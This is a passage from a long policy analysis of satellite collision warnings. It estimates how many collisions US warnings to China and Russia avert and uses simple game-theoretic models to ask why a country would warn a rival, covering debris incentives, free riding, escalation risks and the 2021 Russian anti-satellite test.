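At the International Astronautical Congress in Turkey in October 2026, Nicolls also asked operators everywhere to publish their ephemerides. SpaceX says that Starlink encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites in 2026 and that only about half of their operators shared ephemerides. WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026) reports that, over six months, SpaceX recorded about 164,000 close approaches within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre.

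Most of these were presumably harmless, but by the rule of thumb used earlier, a 10 cm/s change in speed moves a satellite more than 4 km along its path in four hours. SpaceX publishes new Starlink ephemerides every hour and offers other operators a free service that finds close approaches. It also has the most to gain, because it operates most of the working satellites and must avoid satellites whose operators' plans it does not know.

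Nicolls showed a chart at the congress naming the operators that do not share. Sayers (2026) writes in *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* that Chinese and Russian organisations stood out, but that some in the United States, Europe and Japan also declined. They have given no common official reason. Sayers suspects political tension and concerns about data protection.

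Military secrecy is another likely reason. Minter notes in a 2022 opinion column that China and the United States both have spy satellites whose locations and purposes they want to hide from each other. An accurate ephemeris would help a rival hide equipment when a reconnaissance satellite passes over, or aim a weapon at the satellite. Civil satellites can have military uses too. Ukraine's armed forces have relied on Starlink, and Listner describes a 2022 paper in which Chinese military researchers argued that China must be able to disable or destroy the network if it threatened Chinese security.

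The United States tracks Chinese satellites and publishes their orbits, so a Chinese operator that withholds its ephemerides hides its next manoeuvre but not its present orbit. That secrecy matters a great deal for a spy satellite, which may change its orbit to arrive when nobody expects it, but much less for a weather satellite or a commercial internet network. Governments could therefore publish the plans of most civil satellites and leave out the sensitive ones, though the sensitive ones would remain as hard to avoid as before.

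An operator that keeps its plans secret can still check them against the paths SpaceX publishes for Starlink and stay clear. This works until the Starlink satellite also moves, perhaps to avoid something else, after the other operator has decided what to do. If two operators both keep their plans secret, neither can make this check, and they can only send each other messages about single encounters.

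## Judging whether the warnings prevent collisions

American officials have occasionally said how many warnings they send and how many satellites moved afterwards. They do not appear to have published an estimate of how many collisions this prevented. The main public counts cover different periods and different things:

| Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Year to June 2011 | 252 and 147 | Warnings to Russia and to China |
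| May 2010 to June 2011 | About 677 | Warnings to all operators about debris from the Chinese test |
| January 2010 to June 2011 | Over 100 | Manoeuvres in low Earth orbit by warned operators |
| 2014 | About 23 a day | Warnings to all operators |
| 2014 | 121 | Avoidance manoeuvres, three of them by the International Space Station |
| Recent, undated | 650,000 a day | Conjunction data messages |
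| June 2025 to May 2026 | 355,848 | Avoidance manoeuvres by Starlink satellites |

### What the counts measure

The first three figures come from a speech in Prague by Frank Rose of the State Department, published as Rose (2011), *Defining Space Security for the 21st Century*. Rose's 677 warnings went to governments and companies in general, although Clark reported that they went to American satellite owners. That figure overlaps with the other two, because some of the warnings to China and Russia must have concerned Chinese debris. The hundred or so manoeuvres followed warnings of every kind, to every operator, over a longer period, so nobody can work out from these numbers how often a Chinese or Russian satellite moved.

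Neither the State Department nor the military seems to have published a later count by country. China has many times more satellites now, so it probably receives more warnings, although the change in the emergency criteria makes even that uncertain.

The 2014 figures come from Admiral Cecil Haney, then head of Strategic Command. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said the operations center informed more than 8,000 "owners and operators" that year. He presumably meant 8,000 warnings, since 23 a day comes to about 8,400 a year and the world had only some 1,000 working satellites a few years earlier. On these figures, operators made one manoeuvre for every 70 warnings. Better tracking would have shown that many of the approaches were safe, and some operators may have moved without telling the center, so the ratio doesn't show that operators ignored the other 69.

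The daily number of conjunction data messages is about 28,000 times the number of warnings in 2014, but the two figures measure different things. *CAMmary* (2025), a review of methods for planning avoidance manoeuvres, describes these messages as proximity alerts that need further analysis before anyone can call them collision warnings.

Starlink has the largest count of manoeuvres, which SpaceX must explain to the American communications regulator twice a year. SpaceX (2026) reported 207,152 manoeuvres from December 2025 to May 2026. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) gives 148,696 for the previous six months. The figure for the half-year to May 2024 was only about 50,000. The increase is partly due to a change in SpaceX's policy. When the half-yearly figure reached 144,404 in May 2025, de Selding pointed out in *Starlink performed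 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX had lowered the collision probability at which its satellites move, so the rise was a poor measure of conditions in orbit. The threshold is now 3 in 10 million, more than 300 times stricter than the usual 1 in 10,000.

### How many collisions the warnings could avert

The expected number of collisions that warnings prevent in a year is the sum of the collision probabilities removed when operators moved in response. If an approach has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in a collision and a warning leads the operator to move out of the way, that warning adds 0.0001 to the total.

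Rose's figures for Russia and China add up to about 400 warnings a year. The next table gives an upper limit on the number of collisions prevented at each level of risk, because it assumes that both countries heeded every warning, that each manoeuvre removed the whole risk, and that no operator would have moved a satellite without a warning. The last column shows the chance of no collision in ten years if the two countries had ignored every warning. With an average of λ collisions a year, that chance is e^(−10λ).

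| Average risk per warning | Collisions averted a year | One averted every | No collision in ten years, all warnings ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 | 25 years | 67% |
| 1 in 2,500 | 0.16 | 6 years | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 | 2.5 years | 2% |

In the first row, a decade without a collision is more likely than not even if both countries ignore every warning, so it would be weak evidence that they act on them. Without warnings, it would take about 75 years to have a 95% chance of seeing a collision. In the last row, ten years without a collision would be good evidence that somebody was avoiding collisions, though it might be Chinese controllers using Chinese radars rather than American warnings.

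Which row is most accurate depends on the average risk, which nobody has published. The 2010 criteria for low Earth orbit allow a rough estimate. In the plane that analysts use to calculate the probability of collision, the limits of 1 km overall and 200 m vertically enclose a strip of about 795,000 square metres. Over such a small area, the other object is about as likely to pass through one point as another, so the share of warned approaches that would end in a collision is at most the area of the collision circle, πR², divided by the area of the strip. This ratio is about 1 in 10,000 if R is 5 m and 1 in 2,500 if R is 10 m. Repeated warnings about the same approach would make the true average lower. The warnings to China and Russia in 2010 and 2011 therefore probably averted at most 0.04 to 0.16 collisions a year.

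The manoeuvre count suggests a similarly small number of averted collisions. According to *Dodgeball* (2021), a paper on whether satellites can dodge debris, an operator that moves whenever an object might hit will make about (C/r)² needless manoeuvres for each necessary one, where C is the uncertainty in the miss distance and r is the radius of the satellite. With an uncertainty of 100 m and a radius of 3 m, the ratio is about 1,100 to one. By this rule, the 121 manoeuvres of 2014 averted about a tenth of a collision among all the world's satellites. An uncertainty of 30 m would raise the estimate to about one collision.

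Preventing one collision every ten or twenty years can still be worthwhile, because the warnings are cheap to send and the 2009 collision created a large cloud of debris that operators have had to avoid ever since. But a benefit this rare will not show up in the collision record for a long time.

#### If nobody moved

Avoiding collisions has become more important as low Earth orbit has grown more crowded. In *An Orbital House of Cards*, Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025) calculated how soon a collision might happen there if every satellite stopped manoeuvring and lost control of its orientation. They counted the objects in each 1 km thick shell of the orbit, then calculated how often they would meet from their density, speed and size, as if they were molecules in a gas. The average time to a possible collision was 164 days in January 2018, 5.5 days in June 2025 and 2.5 days in May 2026.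 The May 2026 figure implies about a one in three chance of a possible collision within a day.

The calculation counts a "possible" collision whenever two satellites pass within 10 m of each other, or a satellite and a piece of debris pass within 5 m, because a large satellite turned the wrong way could be hit at those distances. If the distances are roughly halved, the June 2025 figure rises to 23 days and the 2018 figure to 701 days. Even 701 days looks pessimistic compared with NASA's 2010 forecast of a collision about every five years, which covered an orbit where most objects could not maneuver at all.

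The change since 2018 is harder to dismiss because it appears whichever distances one chooses. But it reflects the combined value of all manoeuvres, including the routine ones that keep Starlink satellites apart from each other. An American warning to a Chinese operator contributes an unknown and probably tiny part of that value.

Manoeuvres also leave some risk of collision. Hugh Lewis, a professor at the University of Birmingham, told Pultarova that each one reduces the probability of a collision to about one in a million, and that Starlink could reach a million manoeuvres by June 2027. If both figures are right, the chance of at least one collision over those manoeuvres is 63%. His figure for the remaining risk seems too high for current practice, because a satellite with a limit of 3 in 10 million would manoeuvre again at that level of risk. If each manoeuvre instead left a risk exactly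 at that limit, the chance would still be 26%.

### Collisions that no warning could prevent

At about 1:34 a.m. Washington time on 28 February 2024, NASA's TIMED satellite, which studied the upper atmosphere, passed a dead Russian satellite, Cosmos 2221, at an altitude of about 600 km. The US Department of Defense had predicted the approach, and NASA (2024) announced it in advance. But neither satellite could manoeuvre, so people could only wait to see whether TIMED was still working afterwards.

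Via Satellite (2024) reported that LeoLabs, an American company that tracks objects with its own radars, estimated that the two satellites had missed each other by less than 20 m and had a 3% to 8% chance of colliding. Later analysis put the miss distance below 10 m, according to The Space Review's *NASA's strategy for space sustainability*. LeoLabs thought a collision would have produced 2,500 to 7,500 fragments. It was tracking nearly 12,000 fragments in low Earth orbit, so a collision could have increased that number by 20% to 60%. Pam Melroy, then NASA's deputy administrator, called the episode "shocking personally".

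A single pass between two satellites that could not maneuver thus carried about as much collision risk as all the passes covered by a year of warnings to China and Russia in the first row of the table. Even perfect communication between Washington and Moscow would not have reduced the risk of that pass.

Dead rocket bodies face the same kind of risk for decades. *Managing Orbital Debris* (McKnight 2024), a LeoLabs analysis, estimates that one Russian rocket body has about a 1 in 220 chance of being hit in a year. Only some of the objects it meets are working satellites that could move out of its way. Nine such rocket bodies would together be expected to have about 0.04 collisions a year.

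Other collisions happen because nobody has tracked one of the objects. In March 2021, more than ten years after the United States began warning every operator, a piece of a Russian rocket launched in 1996 hit China's weather satellite Yunhai 1-02 at an altitude of about 780 km. NASA (2022) lists it as an accidental collision that produced 37 catalogued pieces of debris. Inverse reports that it was the fifth known accidental collision between tracked objects.

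Jonathan McDowell found only one set of orbital data, from the month of the collision, for the rocket fragment, which was between 10 and 50 cm across. He concluded in *Space collision*, a Space.com article, that trackers had probably noticed the fragment only after it hit something. If so, the US military could not have warned China. But the military also screens satellites against objects missing from the public catalogue, so it may have known of the fragment without having identified it. Neither government appears to have said whether the military sent a warning.

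A small Russian satellite called BLITS had both problems. It was a solid glass ball 17 cm across, built to reflect lasers, and it could not maneuver. In January 2013 its orbit shifted slightly, it began to spin faster and a piece broke off. NASA wrote that April that no known object had hit the satellite, although press reports blamed a known fragment from the Chinese test. The cause was probably a meteoroid or a piece of debris too small to track.

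The damage to China's Shenzhou-20 spacecraft in November 2025 shows how small such a piece can be. The crew noticed a triangular mark on the edge of a window the day before they were due to fly home from the Chinese space station. Leonard David, a Space.com columnist, reports that the mark was about two centimetres long and on the outermost of three panes, which withstands the heat of re-entry. The spacecraft's chief designer, Jia Shijin, told Chinese media that the cracks went through the glass and that the debris was probably less than a millimetre across. He said that in the worst case the outer pane could have come off during the return, and the cabin could then have lost its air.

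The three astronauts came home on 14 November in Shenzhou-21, which had just brought up their replacements. That left the new crew without a safe spacecraft to return in until China launched Shenzhou-22 on 25 November, the first emergency launch of its crewed programme, according to CGTN (2025), China's state broadcaster. The object that hit Shenzhou-20 was probably no more than 1 mm wide, far below the 10 cm that U.S. Space Command gives as its limit for reliable tracking.

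### The missing evidence

To judge what the warnings achieve, an analyst would need to know whether each one arrived, what the operator did, and how much the risk fell as a result. Almost none of this is public for China and Russia, and for years China did not acknowledge the warnings.

It would be easiest to record when warnings are received. If each message had one timestamp for when it left California and another for when it reached someone who could order a manoeuvre, the records would show how many warnings came too late to be useful.

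A reply helps but isn't essential, because American sensors can see whether a satellite moved after a warning. It is harder to tell why it moved. The Chinese space station avoided two Starlink satellites in 2021 without any American warning. The danger can also pass because the other satellite moves. According to SpaceX's filing, five of the ten objects that Starlink satellites dodged most often in the six months to May 2026 were Chinese, and avoiding those five took 7,037 manoeuvres. Outside agreed arrangements, other operators' satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times.

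The military could separate the effect of its warnings from these other causes by comparing approaches just inside and just outside its emergency criteria. For example, it could compare approaches with miss distances just under 1 km, which trigger warnings, with approaches that have the same probability of collision but miss distances just over 1 km, which don't. If Chinese satellites move much more often in the first group, the warnings are probably the reason. Comparing approaches with probabilities just above and below 1 in 10,000 would be less convincing, because many operators use that number as their own limit.

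Analysts could also compare how Chinese and Russian satellites behaved before and after China switched to direct e-mail. China began to receive warnings directly in late 2014 or early 2015, while Russia apparently stayed on the diplomatic route for some time. If faster delivery mattered, Chinese satellites should have started to move earlier or more often before dangerous approaches, relative to Russian ones. China was also improving its own sensors in those years, which could have produced the same pattern, so analysts would have to look for a sudden change when the switch happened.

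The fall in risk from a manoeuvre is the difference between two collision probabilities, both calculated with the best tracking available after the event: one for the path the satellite would have followed without the manoeuvre, and one for the path it took. Adding up these differences over all the manoeuvres that the warnings caused gives the average number of collisions they averted. Subtracting the last estimate of the probability from the first would also credit the warning with changes caused by the tracking data. The estimate usually drops as new tracking arrives, even if neither object manoeuvres, and Balch and colleagues showed that worse data can lower it too.

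Even that total would be approximate. McKnight compared the yearly collision risk to the Russian rocket body with the sum of the probabilities in its conjunction data messages, and the two estimates agreed only to within a factor of eight.

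## Why warning a rival can serve the country that warns

The warnings may prevent only one collision in many years, but American officials have defended them as a way to protect the United States. In his 2010 paper, Bird argued that no nation benefits when a collision pollutes space, and that the United States might suffer most because it depends so much on satellites. He conceded that one could therefore call it "selfish" to help every operator make an informed decision.

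Hyten gave a similar answer to Mirsky and Greenemeier in February 2015, in *Air Force Space Command General on Keeping Space Collision-Free*, a Scientific American podcast. He knew that some people feared the United States was giving away critical information, but he said, "No, we're protecting ourselves." His command had sent four or five warnings directly to China in the few months since China had asked for direct delivery.

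At a hearing in May 2021, Senator Mark Kelly, a former astronaut, asked whether the military always warned adversaries about approaching debris, "because there's also benefit for us", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Kelly once had to steer a space shuttle around debris from a Chinese weapons test.

### Who loses most from debris

Bird's argument depends on the United States having more to lose than other countries. D'Amico, Bogdanowitsch and Wang (2025), in *Space Safety and Sustainability*, count more than 9,000 American and more than 1,000 Chinese satellites active in November 2024. If debris hit satellites at random, the United States would lose about nine for every one China lost. That ratio overstates the difference in value, because about 7,500 of the American satellites belonged to Starlink, and SpaceX can replace one of those far more easily than the government can replace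 a large reconnaissance satellite. But the other 1,500 or so American satellites probably still outnumbered China's whole fleet.

Flying at a different height from the rival's satellites offers limited protection. *Space Sustainability* (2026) notes that the 2009 collision happened at 790 km but scattered debris between 200 km and 1,700 km. The danger also lasts for years. *Averting 'Gravity'* (Gopalan and Honnappa, 2026) reports that the International Space Station had to be moved in November 2024 to avoid a piece of Fengyun-1C, almost eighteen years after the Chinese test. It adds that nobody has yet removed any debris from orbit. The missions closest to doing so cost about $100 million each and all target large objects, while a collision produces thousands of fragments, so for now a country that wants to avoid the harm has to prevent the collision.

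### A test for when to warn

The officials' reasoning can be written as a test. A country should warn its rival if

q·p·(D − w·V) > c.

Here p is the chance of a collision if nobody sends a warning, and q is the chance that a warning averts it. D is the harm the debris would do to the country that warns, V is the value of the rival's satellite, and c is the harm from whatever the message reveals plus the small expense of sending it.

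The remaining term, w, is the weight the warning country puts on relative gains, or how much it treats a rival's gain as its own loss. At w = 0, the country does not care what happens to the rival's satellite. At w = 1, it values every dollar the rival loses as much as a dollar of its own. A successful warning saves the rival's satellite, so w·V counts against sending the warning.

Suppose that p is 1 in 1,000, q is 0.5, D is $200 million, V is $300 million and w is 0.2. These numbers are invented, but D is not unreasonably high, since it is less than a week of Starlink's 2025 revenue, which Gopalan and Honnappa put at $11.4 billion. The bracket comes to $140 million, and the warning is worth $70,000 before the cost of disclosure. The table shows the effect of changing these values one or two at a time.

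| Case | Value of the warning before c |
|---|---|
| Values as above | $70,000 |
| Chance of collision only 1 in 10,000 | $7,000 |
| Rival rarely acts on warnings (q = 0.05) | $7,000 |
| w = 2/3 | Zero |
| w = 1 | −$50,000 |
| w = 1, and the other object is the warning country's own $500 million satellite | $200,000 |

A small p or q makes a warning less valuable but not harmful. If a message takes almost no effort to send, it is worth sending even to someone who rarely reads it. Only the bracket can be negative, and with these values that happens when w exceeds D/V, which is two thirds.

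In the last row, the country that warns would also lose its own satellite in a collision, so D rises to $700 million. Warning then benefits even a country that counts the rival's whole loss as its own gain. This case best fits an American satellite that cannot maneuver, such as NASA's TIMED. If the American satellite has thrusters, its operator can avoid the collision without help, and the warning mainly keeps both satellites from maneuvering in the same direction.

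#### What a rival's loss is worth

In peacetime, w, the fraction of a rival's loss that the United States counts as its own gain, is probably well below two thirds for most satellites. China has so many satellites that losing one would barely weaken it, and it could launch a replacement. An American planner would have little reason to count a Chinese loss of $300 million as a gain of $200 million or more. The fraction would be higher for a satellite with a rare military function.

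In *International cooperation and competition in orbit-use management*, Jain and Rao (2022) build a mathematical model of countries that share the same orbits. They mention in a footnote that a country might prefer that debris destroy a rival's satellites despite the risk to its own, particularly if it gains little from satellite services. They leave that case to later research, and accept that their results overstate the prospects for cooperation if countries want to weaken each other's satellite industries. But they also expect countries that rely on satellites for security to have an extra reason to keep orbits clean, which is similar to Bird's view of the United States.

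By the same test, China has much less reason to warn the United States. If debris losses follow the nine-to-one ratio of satellites, debris that costs the United States $200 million costs China about $22 million. The formula above omits the rival's debris losses, but including them only slightly lowers the w at which the United States stops benefiting from a warning, from 67% to 62%. Now suppose Chinese trackers see debris approaching an American satellite worth $300 million. A collision would cost China $22 million and the United States $500 million, so China would do better to stay silent once w exceeds about 4%.

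This may help explain why almost all the warnings have gone from the United States to China. CNSA's message to NASA in October 2025 fits this explanation, since China would have lost one of its own satellites in a collision. But a single message is weak evidence, and poor relations could explain China's earlier silence just as well. As China builds its large satellite networks, it will have more to lose from debris and more reason to warn others.

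### Why a warning is not a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but if both refuse, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Cooperation then needs a treaty, punishment or a long relationship to last. The United States has continued its warnings for years without any of these.

Suppose two countries can each warn the other, the values are the same as in the first case, and disclosure costs $10,000. Sending a warning is then worth $60,000 to the sender, and receiving one is worth $150,000, counting only the satellite it may save. The table compares this with removing a piece of debris, which costs 50 and brings each of two countries a benefit of 30. It gives the results for countries A and B if each has one warning to send or one piece of debris to remove.

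| | Warnings, in thousands of dollars | Debris removal, in the same units as its cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Both act** | A 210, B 210 | A 10, B 10 |
| **Only A acts** | A 60, B 150 | A −20, B 30 |
| **Neither acts** | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |

If B sends warnings, A gets 210 by doing the same and 150 by staying silent. If B stays silent, A gets 60 by warning and nothing by staying silent. A should therefore warn in either case, and it does not need to trust B or wait for a reply. With debris removal, A always does better by leaving the work to B. Neither country removes anything, although both would gain if both did.

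The Russian rocket body discussed earlier has about a 1 in 220 chance of being hit each year. Suppose a collision would cost the United States $200 million and all countries together $500 million. Over fifty years, ignoring interest, removing the rocket body would save the United States about $45 million on average and all countries together about $114 million. A $100 million removal mission would therefore be worth the price for all countries together, but not for the United States alone.

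Singer and Musacchio (2010), in *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations*, write that nations invest too little in limiting their debris because they pay the whole cost but receive only a fraction of the benefit. *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* (2026) describes the central task as narrowing the gap between what the paying party gains and what all operators gain. One way to narrow it is for satellite operators to pay the companies that remove debris, and *Space Logistics Analysis and Incentive Design for Commercialization of Orbital Debris Remediation* (2025) examines how government agencies could arrange such payments. Warnings also benefit many countries that do not pay for them, but they are so cheap that the American share of the benefit can cover the whole cost.

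Even debris removal is not always a prisoner's dilemma. In Jain and Rao's model, the Kessler effect sets in beyond a certain level of debris, and two outcomes can be stable. Either every country does nothing, or all of them share equally the work of keeping debris just below that level. Sharing is stable if the catastrophe would harm each country enough that none wants to cause it by doing less than its share. It still requires each country to expect the others to do their part.

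#### Free riding

The United States already needs its tracking network to watch for missiles and protect its own satellites, so sending one more warning adds very little to the cost. If China received free warnings, it could spend less on its own radars and telescopes and would get part of its safety at American expense. But charging for the service could leave everyone less safe. Some of the satellite operators Silverstein interviewed said that fees would exclude some users, and that operators who knew less about urgent dangers would also endanger those who had paid for good data.

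Free riding could get worse if several countries were able to send the same warning. *Space Debris Removal* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2018) discusses the volunteer's dilemma, a game in which one contribution is enough for everybody. Each player would rather contribute than have nobody do so, but hopes that someone else will. The more players there are, the less likely each one is to volunteer.

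In the game's standard solution, if the warning is worth $70,000 to each of n countries and costs its sender $10,000, each country sends it with probability 1 − (1/7)^(1/(n−1)). With two countries, each sends it 86% of the time, and the chance that neither does is 2%. With ten, each sends it only 19% of the time, and the chance that none does rises to about 12%. This assumes that the countries cannot agree who is responsible. A public American commitment to warn every operator removes most of the uncertainty about who will send the warning, and the United States has good reason to make it because it has the most to lose.

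### Whether safer orbits encourage recklessness

Warnings could also defeat their own purpose if operators respond to greater safety by taking more risks. This objection is serious because orbits are economically a commons, a resource that anyone may use and nobody owns.

Rao, Burgess and Kaffine (2020), in *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry*, point out that companies do not pay for the collision risk their satellites impose on others. As long as a launch is profitable, some company will make it. If companies accept a 0.1% chance of losing a satellite each year and a new technology reduces that chance, they will launch more satellites until the risk is back at 0.1%.

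"Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry" estimates that removing half of all debris every year at no cost would recover at most 9.5% of the value that unrestricted access destroys, and in the worst case would add about 3% to the losses by attracting more launches. The paper proposes a yearly fee for each satellite in orbit, rising from about $14,900 in 2020 to $235,000 in 2040, and projects that this would increase the value of the industry from around $600 billion to $3 trillion. The gains from the fee were similar when the model assumed better collision avoidance, so warnings do not remove the incentive to launch too many satellites. The paper describes its projections as correct only to an order of magnitude, and they do not use data from the large satellite networks.

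Warnings may still be useful. Jain and Rao also account for extra launches, and find that efforts to limit debris still leave less of it in orbit. This holds in their model if the debris from one new satellite has less than a 50% chance of destroying another, a condition they consider likely to hold now and in the future. The warnings to China and Russia are also only a small part of orbital safety, and probably prevent so few collisions that hardly any company would plan an additional launch because of them.

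A Chinese operator might still fly closer to other satellites because it expects the Americans to warn it. If warnings prevent half of collisions, the number of dangerous approaches would have to double before collisions returned to their old level. If warnings prevent only a tenth, an 11% increase would be enough. The objection is therefore strongest against unreliable warnings that operators trust too much. But a warning, unlike insurance, does not compensate the operator for a lost satellite, so the operator keeps a strong reason to be careful.

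Gopalan and Honnappa show how better collision avoidance could also raise the stakes. In their model, the chance that a satellite fails to avoid a collision course is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀)·N/(N + K),

where N is the number of fragments, K measures how many the operators can cope with, and f₀ is the failure rate in a clean orbit. If f₀ is 5%, the failure rate climbs to 52.5% when N equals K. More debris causes more failures, which cause more debris. At the same rate of launches, an orbit can therefore settle into either a clean state or a dirty one.

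Cutting f₀ from 10% to 0.5% lets the orbit take 56% more launches before it tips into the dirty state, but to recover from that state, operators have to cut launches by 39% instead of 15%. The debris count also lags, so launches could pass the tipping point well before the data showed it. The model's numbers are only illustrative, but launches have already grown by a similar proportion, from 2,695 satellites in 2024 to 4,434 in 2025.

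For any given number of launches, better collision avoidance still makes a runaway chain of collisions less likely. The danger comes from using the room it creates to launch more satellites. Gopalan and Honnappa propose limiting launches according to the number of fragments already in orbit. A government could support such a limit while continuing to send warnings.

### The military value of the data

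Hyten's critics worried about c, the cost of disclosure. A rival learns most by collecting many messages, so it makes sense to compare costs and benefits over a year. The earlier estimate of average risk and the other values from the first case imply that each of the 147 warnings the United States sent China in the year to June 2011 was worth at most $7,000 to $28,000, or at most $1 million to $4 million in total.

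That is a small sum for a military power. If the messages helped China find a secret American satellite, or hide one of its own at an important moment, the damage could easily be greater. The case for warning a rival is therefore strongest when the message contains little beyond what the operator needs, and the military does withhold its most revealing data. Bird writes that officials reconsidered some old security rules and decided "in some cases" that not sharing data was riskier than sharing it, which suggests that they kept other restrictions.

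Experts from rising space powers told Silverstein that if their countries shared data for avoiding collisions, a foreign military could, and probably would, use it to plan attacks on their satellites. Western experts replied that any state able to harm a satellite probably has military sensors far better than commercial ones.

That reply is fairly convincing for a country such as China, but less so for one that has a weapon and poor tracking. It also does not address the American worry about revealing how good American sensors are. Warning China about debris approaching a Chinese satellite would do little to help China target anything, since it already knows where its satellite is and has no reason to attack the debris.

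### Warnings as leverage

If China benefits from the warnings, the United States could threaten to stop them unless China offered something in return. In the first case, withholding a warning would cost China an average of $150,000 because it might lose its satellite. It would also cost the United States $70,000, minus whatever the disclosure would have cost. Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that the United States would carry out a threat that did it so much harm, especially when the debris might hit American satellites for decades.

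The threat would also give China another reason to stop depending on American data. Silverstein describes a telescope network that China leads through the Asia-Pacific Space Cooperation Organization. The network began work in 2012 with sites in Iran, Pakistan and Peru, and later added Indonesia and Thailand. Beijing Review (2025), a Chinese state magazine, complains that many newer space countries rely on shared data that may be imprecise or out of date, which makes coordination difficult. Operators who thought Washington might withhold a warning for political reasons would have to be suspicious when none came.

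Better Chinese tracking would reduce American leverage, but it would also make the United States safer by helping to prevent collisions. The United States can still bargain over other services, such as checking whether a planned manoeuvre would create new risks, without making emergency warnings part of the deal.

### Information and influence in return

As the Pentagon prepared to make the warnings a routine service, its head of space policy, Gregory Schulte, hoped other countries would respond by telling the United States their satellites' positions and planned manoeuvres. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he compared the warnings to GPS, which the United States built to help its ships navigate and the whole world now uses.

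Most of that information has not arrived. John Hill, a senior Pentagon official at the 2021 hearing, said that China and Russia often did not pick up the phone or reply, though he added that they sometimes did. Some operators also still do not share their plans, even though SpaceX offers free screening. The case for warning China does not depend on receiving information in return, because the formula above does not include it.

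The United States has gained more influence over the technical rules by pushing for a standard message format. Operators who build their software around that format have a reason to keep using it, so the countries that help write it keep a say in what operators tell each other. This influence has limits, since China uses American warnings but rejected the American thresholds after the 2021 Starlink dispute.

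One argument for the warnings is that they give officials on both sides a harmless reason to deal with each other. In his 2011 speech, for example, Rose said the United States expected to host a Russian visit to the operations center in California later that year. The experts Silverstein interviewed disagreed about how much the data's military origin affects trust, but those from industry supported exchanging it even between countries that distrust each other. In 2014, Breaking Defense suggested that the warnings would also prove to China that following international rules brings practical benefits, but this argument is weaker because the United States sends emergency warnings whether or not a country follows the rules.

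### Accidents mistaken for attacks

A satellite that suddenly stops transmitting may have hit debris, suffered a fault or come under attack, and its owner may not know which for hours or days. D'Amico and colleagues warn that one superpower could mistake a debris strike for an attack by another and set off an escalation by responding. MacDonald, Freeman and McFarland (2023), in *China and Strategic Instability in Space*, also see a growing risk of conflict from accidental collisions that look hostile. They are particularly concerned about satellites and sensors that support both nuclear and conventional forces, because damage to one could look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

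A warning may prevent the collision. If it does not, it gives the owner an innocent explanation for the satellite's failure before it happens. That explanation can matter even when the satellite has no thrusters or the warning arrives too late for a manoeuvre.

Even a tiny chance of escalation could add a lot to a warning's value in the test. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 collisions between a Chinese satellite and debris would lead to a conflict costing the United States $1 trillion. That adds $100 million to the average cost of such a collision. If a warning that China reads removes this danger whether or not the satellite escapes, the warning is worth another $100,000 at a collision probability of 1 in 1,000, more than the $70,000 in the first case. Nobody knows the real chance of escalation, and the added value is proportional to it. If the chance were 1 in a million, the warning would be worth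 only another $1,000.

The explanation works only if the owner believes it. A government planning an attack could first send a false warning to disguise it, so a suspicious rival would want to check the prediction with its own sensors or those of a third country. It could do so with a full message that includes the predicted orbits, but would have much less to check in a short notice of the time and distance. The warning must also reach the people who would advise their leaders in a crisis, which it cannot do if nobody at the Beijing institute opens the e-mail.

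Warnings could make some accidents look more suspicious. The United States cannot warn of collisions with debris that is too small to track. If Chinese officials came to expect a warning before every collision, they might take a collision without one as evidence of an attack. American officials can reduce this risk by publicly disclosing the size of the smallest objects they can track.

D'Amico and colleagues suggest that the United States, Russia and China develop ways for all countries to tell a debris impact from a deliberate strike. For example, sensors on a satellite could record the force and direction of an impact, and trackers could look for new fragments nearby. This evidence would also help explain collisions that nobody can predict. However, each government would have to trust the instruments, and a military satellite's owner might be unwilling to share the data.

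## Whether to keep warning a rival that tests space weapons

The United States began warning China after China had destroyed a satellite, and it kept warning Russia after Russia destroyed one in 2021. A weapon test alone has never ended the practice. Whether the warnings should continue during a crisis or a war is a harder question. By December 2026, the United States had acknowledged having weapons in orbit, and China had fired one in orbit.

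### The destruction of Cosmos 1408, November 2021

On 15 November 2021 Russia fired a missile from the ground at Cosmos 1408, a dead satellite of about two tonnes launched in 1982. US Space Command initially counted more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris, according to U.S. European Command's *Russian Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris*. Space Command expected hundreds of thousands of smaller pieces.

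Payload reports that the crew of the International Space Station, which included Russian cosmonauts, took shelter in their Dragon and Soyuz capsules. General Shaw of Space Command had seen signs that a test was coming. He told a conference that he had hoped Russia would miss on purpose, which would have tested the weapon without making debris, but that he "was wrong," according to Payload.

The Russian test took place at about 480 km, low enough for drag to clear most of the fragments quickly. NASA (2023) lists 1,785 catalogued pieces, of which 364, or about a fifth, were still in orbit on 31 January 2023, little more than fourteen months after the test. On the same date, sixteen years after the Chinese test, about four fifths of the Fengyun-1C fragments were still in orbit.

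The fragments had to pass through the station's altitude on their way down. Oltrogge (2022), chief scientist of the tracking company COMSPOC, predicted that the station would become less safe as they sank towards it. On 6 August 2023 the station had to move to avoid one of them. NASA's *ISS Maneuvers to Avoid Potential Collisions Twice in August 2023* (2023) records that a docked Russian cargo ship fired its thrusters to move the station.

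#### Why the close approaches came in waves

COMSPOC called the surges of close approaches "conjunction squalls". It predicted 40,000 approaches from the Russian test alone in the first week of April 2022, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Russian ASAT test creating thousands of conjunction alerts for satellite operators*. Another squall affected a newly launched group of Starlink satellites on 6 August. The Independent's *Russian space debris that ‘endangered’ ISS keeps almost crashing into Starlink satellites* reports more than 6,000 approaches within 10 km, involving 841 satellites. Most passes at such distances are harmless.

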